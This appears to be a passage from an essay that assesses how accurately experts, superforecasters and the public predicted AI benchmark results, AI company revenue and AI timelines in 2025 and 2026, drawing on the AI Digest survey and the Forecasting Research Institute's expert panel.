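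Some of the results in the table are less certain than they appear. The RE-Bench figure comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher. OSWorld's developers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and Epoch AI raised its result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing the analysis. The FrontierMath result comes from Epoch AI's own evaluations, in which o3 had scored at most about 18.7%, compared with the 24% OpenAI reported. The Cybench forecast would still be poor despite these uncertainties, but they make the accurate forecasts on RE-Bench and FrontierMath less impressive.

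### A lean towards fast progress no longer helped

Answers to most of the survey's questions were positively correlated. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected them later.

Higher forecasts did better on every AI benchmark in the XPT, but they had no advantage for 2025. Across the five benchmarks, respondents who gave later dates had an average score of 0.059, compared with −0.014 for those who gave earlier dates, where higher is better. Individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2, and a difference this small could easily be chance (p = 0.39). Higher forecasts did better on Cybench and OSWorld but worse on SWE-bench Verified. When the median forecast is already about right, forecasting higher or lower than the median does little to improve accuracy.

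However, the comparison includes only people who were optimistic to different degrees. Even the respondents with later dates mostly expected human-level machines by 2040, and they might still have forecast more accurately than real sceptics because they expected faster progress.

The survey can't show whether the XPT's experts would have kept their lead. AI Digest asked respondents how many years of experience they had and planned to compare AI experts with other people, but Epoch AI's analysis groups respondents only by when they expected human-level machines. Epoch AI mentions that Ajeya Cotra came third and that Peter Wildeford, who often places near the top of forecasting contests, came 14th. Both results are strong, but they belong to two well-known people picked from 421 respondents.

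In one case, specialist knowledge made a forecast worse. Epoch AI built FrontierMath, and the analyst who wrote up the survey had predicted in May 2025 that the record would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year. He thought even 75% was a reasonable forecast, because about three-quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level. But a problem's level turned out to be a poor predictor of whether AI could solve it, partly because a system can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument. His forecast was further off than the survey median, although he knew much more about the test than the typical respondent and had several more months of evidence.

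### Revenue, public concern and confidence intervals

Outside the benchmarks, the survey's two largest errors were an underestimate and an overestimate. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue (a month's revenue multiplied by 12) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The median forecast for the share of Americans naming computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem was 2%, but the actual share was about 0.6%.

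Part of the revenue error came from another old baseline. Respondents saw a total of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's figure from August 2024, but the companies' annualised revenue had reached about $6.4 billion by December. The median forecast was 3.4 times the total they saw. The same multiple of the December figure would have been about $22 billion, still well short of the result. So people who expected unusually fast AI progress underestimated how much customers would pay for it and overestimated public alarm.

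Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Epoch AI counts all three as having happened. The average Brier score is 0.26, marginally worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Nearly two-thirds of the total error comes from the weapons question, which AI Digest had expected to leave unresolved because OpenAI had replaced the rating system.

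Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. About 81% of the ranges for the five benchmarks contained the result. That looks like much better calibration than the Hypermind contestants showed in 2021. But fewer than half of the people who answered each benchmark question gave a usable range, and those who did may have been the more practised forecasters. Only 58% of the ranges for revenue contained the result.

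### The Forecasting Research Institute's new panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel allows a direct comparison of experts and superforecasters. It has more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The superforecasters either finished in the top 2% of an earlier tournament on world events or are certified by the company Good Judgment. The experts include computer scientists, people in the AI industry, economists and policy specialists. They are a much broader group than the roughly 30 AI experts in the XPT, so a change in the gap between experts and superforecasters could simply reflect a change in who the experts are.

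The panel's experts were still underestimating progress on benchmarks at the end of 2025. From 20 November to 20 December, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed them about the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems for the third quarter of 2025. The best score for 2026 therefore can't be lower than 33%.

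According to a reader's comment under the institute's post, the set had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best models at the time of the survey had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. The forecast of 14% is about two problems out of 15, so the result beat it by about three problems. A later set may be harder, but the best score on any set counts, so a lucky set can only raise the answer. Even so, the median expert had expected this score to take about five years, and it took weeks.

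The institute's summary doesn't give the superforecasters' median for 2026, so this result doesn't show which group was more accurate. The institute found that the groups generally gave similar forecasts in this survey, but where they disagreed, the experts tended to expect more progress. For example, the median forecasts for the capacity of the world's largest data centres in 2030 were 92 gigawatts for experts and 86 for superforecasters, a difference that was not statistically significant. In an earlier survey, the groups gave almost identical probabilities, 20.4% and 20.5%, that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2030. There was no large gap between the groups here like the one on the XPT's benchmark questions.

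### Superforecasters move ahead of the experts

In 2026 the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts on several questions. The dates in the table are medians.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| When AI will beat superforecasters on ForecastBench | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |
| Longest software task AI can do with 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
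| When AI will have 80% success on 8-hour tasks | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

The last two rows come from a survey held from 20 April to 11 May 2026, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Both concern METR's time horizon. A system with an 80% time horizon of three hours succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that would take a human expert three hours.

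When the survey opened, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That passed the public's median for the end of the year and came within half an hour of the experts' and superforecasters' medians. For the experts' median to be right, the record would have to rise by less than 10% over at least seven more months. The question hasn't resolved, but both groups' medians are likely to prove too low. If so, the 0.1-hour difference between them will hardly matter and shouldn't count as a win for the superforecasters.

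The groups differed much more on 8-hour tasks. A rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 would mean doubling about every seven months, and the same pace would reach 8 hours in the second half of 2027. The experts' median date was 2030, so they seem to have expected a sharp slowdown after 2026, while the superforecasters expected a milder one. A group's two medians may come from different people, though, so they may not be exactly consistent. If the milestone comes in 2027, the superforecasters will have been closer. But, like the experts' lead in the XPT, that could reflect only a tendency to predict faster progress rather than greater skill.

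*i underestimated ai capabilities again* describes a forecast for the end of 2026 of METR's 50% horizon, the task length at which a system succeeds half the time. The past trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. The forecaster predicted 24 hours in case the trend had sped up, but judging by the post's title, that was still too low.

The ForecastBench row is different because superforecasters are arguably the domain experts on this question. They know more than most AI specialists about forecasting tournaments and how to score them. Their early date also needn't mean that they expect faster AI progress in general. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) quotes the panel's explanations, in which superforecasters were among those who said most clearly that the test favours machines. The human baseline dates from 2024, many questions reward access to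 data, and new systems enter every two weeks, so one could pass the baseline by chance. These are good reasons to expect an early date, although Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in playing down the milestone.

The superforecasters' date has held up well so far. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the ForecastBench leaderboard, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. One of them, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets. The institute describes the results as parity rather than a win, and warns that comparisons with a 2024 baseline become less reliable over time. It planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026.

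### Did the same people change their minds?

The panel's best evidence on whether a forecasting tendency fades comes from a question it asked in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026. Participants estimated how important AI would be by 2040 on forecaster Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

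The gap fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17, mainly because the superforecasters moved further. This can't be due to different people joining the panel. It fits the idea that the superforecasters' caution in 2022 was a bias they could correct with evidence, rather than a lasting inability to judge AI. But the experts still expected more on this scale, so the superforecasters had overtaken them on some questions about dates and benchmarks but not in their overall view of AI.

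The groups' median dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) were also close. The institute defined AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost, and asked when most of the panel would agree that it exists. Both groups gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts. In the XPT, the superforecasters had given later dates than the experts on related questions. Part of the reversal may come from the new mix of experts, since economists and policy specialists might expect slower progress than the AI experts who joined the XPT. Comparing only the computer scientists with the superforecasters would help show how much of the reversal comes from this change.

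Better evidence of discrimination would come from forecasters who expect more progress than their peers on some questions and less on others, and are right both times. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel's research, has made forecasts that differ from the median in both directions. He gives a 40% chance that AI will solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030, about twice the median of either group. But he expects driverless cars to provide only 2.2% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027, compared with the experts' median of 7.3%.

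The difference is consistent with his view that AI's abilities will grow faster than companies can put them to use. Driverless cars, for example, need factories and permission from one city after another. Neither question has resolved, and two forecasts from one person would prove little even if they had. But the panel has hundreds of participants, and its questions cover hiring, company valuations and data centres as well as benchmarks. As those questions resolve, the institute will be able to check whether the people who did best on the earliest ones also do best on the rest.
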